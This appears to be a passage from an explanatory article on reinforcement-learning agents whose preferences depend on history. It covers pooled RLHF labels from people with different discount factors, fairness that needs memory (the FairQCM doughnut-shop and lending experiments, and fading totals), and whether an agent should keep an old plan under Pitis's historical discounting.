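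*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives a general way to find the smallest memory that such preferences need. Two histories can share a memory state if they end in the same physical state, each future plan is equally good after either one, and they remain interchangeable after any same further step. The algorithm L* merges histories with identical rows on much the same principle. If only future benefits count, Alice and Bob's robot can merge all histories that have the same length and end in the same physical state, so the only extra memory it needs is again the clock.

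### Feedback pooled from several people

Kaufmann and colleagues point out that RLHF does not specify whose preferences the agent should follow. Developers commonly collect labels from several people, who may disagree. If those people differ in patience, their pooled labels can contradict each other even if each person is consistent.

Suppose half the labellers are like Alice and half are like Bob, and they compare clips by discounted benefit, with the random variation that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. About 51% choose 10 points now over 14 points one step later, but only 36% do if both clips begin with three uneventful steps. A memoryless reward model with discount factor γ cannot match both majorities. If it assigns reward a to the smaller benefit and b to the larger, matching the first majority requires a > γb, while matching the second requires γ³a < γ⁴b, which simplifies to a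 < γb.

Someone who fits a single set of preferences to such labels may conclude that people are present-biased, meaning that they prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later, but reverse that preference when both rewards are delayed equally. Jackson and Yariv show that combining different discount factors by a weighted sum always produces this pattern. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a benefit t steps away is 1/(t + 1), a curve known as hyperbolic discounting. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) presents learning agents that can handle such curves by adding information to the state, and that reproduce human-like preference reversals. But when the labels are pooled from people with different discount factors, an agent that does this reproduces a reversal that none of the labellers shows individually.

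Giving the reward model the time step as an input doesn't fully solve the problem, because short clips don't show when the plan began. If people judge each clip as if the plan began at its first step, they give the same labels to a clip from the start of a task and an identical one from step 300. Both sets of labels then reflect the weights that Alice's and Bob's views have at the start of the plan, so the reward model learns the preferences of an agent that keeps restarting its plan.

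A designer who wants the agent to keep its plans therefore needs to know who gave each label. The designer can then estimate a reward and a discount factor for each person, or each group of similar people, and combine them with weights that change over time. For summaries of Reddit posts, *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) groups workers with similar preferences and trains a separate reward model for each group, which improved the models' win rate. A summary can be tailored to one group of readers, but the designer of a robot that serves both Alice and Bob would still have to combine the models.

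### Whose turn it is

Fairness can also require memory, even when everyone is equally patient. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to send 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses, but under the first plan country B has none for the first two months.

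Alamdari and colleagues distinguish fairness by when somebody checks it: only at the end (long-term), at regular intervals (periodic), at every step (anytime), or when some condition holds, such as after each million doses (bounded). In each case, one function summarises how well each person has done so far, and another turns that summary into a fairness score. They prove that a finite memory can always supply the summary if and only if a finite-state machine can compute that summary. A finite-state machine cannot compute a running total with no upper limit, although such a total causes no difficulty in short episodes.

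Their main experiment simulates a shop that bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter 80% of the time, and a doughnut offered to an absent customer goes to waste. After each successful sale, the reward is

Σᵢ log(doughnuts customer i has received + 1)

If one customer has had three doughnuts and another has had one, giving the next doughnut to the first makes the two customers' part of the sum log 5 + log 2 = log 10. Giving it to the second makes it log 4 + log 3 = log 12, which is larger, so the second should get it. The same people are at the counter whichever of them has had more, so the choice can only be made from the record of earlier sales.

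The team's method, FairQCM, stores these counts and also learns from imagined ones. After each real sale, it works out what the reward and the new counts would have been if customers had previously received slightly more doughnuts. Agents with reward machines can learn in the same way. FairQCM achieved higher fairness scores than agents with the same counts but no imagined experience. It also outscored a recurrent network that had to learn what to remember. In a simulation where a bank had to lend equally often to two groups and still make a 10% profit, FairQCM again did best.

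In the doughnut shop, FairQCM's advantage over an agent with the same counts came from its training method, not a better memory. FairQCM also trained on larger batches than that agent (2,048 experiences compared with 64), so the imagined experiences may not explain the whole difference.

Long episodes cause a different problem. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, trained agents to divide two items per step among ten recipients, two of whom always had high needs. Agents that stored complete totals learned to share fairly in episodes of up to 500 steps. At 10,000 steps they did no better than agents without memory. Kumar and Yeoh's solution is to let the past fade:

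new total = γₚ × old total + latest benefit

With γₚ = 0.99, a benefit loses half its influence after 69 steps, and if each benefit is at most 1, the total never exceeds 100. Agents with fading totals learned to share fairly at every episode length tested.

Fading also changes what counts as fair. Suppose Alice has received benefits for ten steps before Bob joins. If the agent tracks complete totals, it may give Bob everything until he catches up, which seems harsh on Alice because Bob wasn't there to be passed over. Fading the totals reduces this effect, but it also means that a real injustice stops counting if it happened long enough ago. The fading rate should therefore depend on which past differences people think still matter, as well as on what an agent can learn.

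### Should an old plan still bind?

The simplest way to avoid conflict between discount factors is to insist on a single one. *The aggregation of preferences* (Zuber, 2011) had already studied societies whose preferences match any unanimous preference of their members, don't depend on the past and are time consistent. It showed that such preferences can be stationary, meaning that delaying two options equally never changes their order, only if everyone has the same constant discount rate. Pitis leaves open whether there is an objectively correct discount factor to impose on everyone.

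However, a common discount factor can lead an agent to reject an option that everyone prefers. Suppose option X gives Bob 6 points now and Alice 12 at the next step, while option Y gives Alice 10 now and Bob 11 at the next step. Alice values X at 10.8 and Y at 10, and Bob values X at 6 and Y at 5.5, so both prefer X. If an agent applies a discount factor of 0.7 to both people's points, the total is 14.4 for X and 17.7 for Y, so it chooses Y.

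Another response is to give up an axiom. The robot could obey Alice alone if we dropped the requirement that everyone's preferences can matter. If we gave up dynamic consistency instead, it could keep restarting, like the agent that never starts work. Pitis acknowledges that economists have long debated both dynamic consistency and the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom.

Experiments don't show which axiom people would give up. In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014), participants chose payments for groups of people with different discount factors. Three quarters showed present bias, and less than 2% met the researchers' standard of time consistency. But Millner and Heal object that the participants only made one-off choices between fixed schedules. Someone who prefers 105 now to 160 next period, but 160 in two periods to 105 in one, has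 violated stationarity but not necessarily time consistency. To test time consistency, the researchers would have had to let a period pass and ask again. A robot that keeps its plan in the first example also violates stationarity, since it would take 10 points now over 14 a step later, but not if both rewards were three steps further away.

Whether a planner should keep to the original plan may depend on whether the same people are still involved. Millner and Heal imagine twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune at age 60. Ada spends quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who resets the twins' weights to be equal gives some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed her share. The same reasoning supports letting Bob's weight shrink, since the original plan favoured him early on.

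They contrast this with a country that decides in each generation how much oil to extract. Later citizens never agreed to the first generation's plan, and Millner and Heal think those citizens will probably decide afresh, but don't argue that they should. Pitis goes further and argues that a generation should not be stuck carrying out its ancestors' preferences.

Pitis's compromise, called historical discounting, moves the weights part of the way back towards the current generation's starting weights at every step. A parameter η between 0 and 1 sets how much of the old weights the agent keeps. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, about once every ten days, instead of immediate play. If η is 1, the agent plays once and works forever, which is worth 3.20 by the original preferences but doesn't adapt to the new ones. If η is 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days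 and then plays every ten days. This plan adapts to the new preferences and is still worth 3.105 by the original ones, only 3% less.
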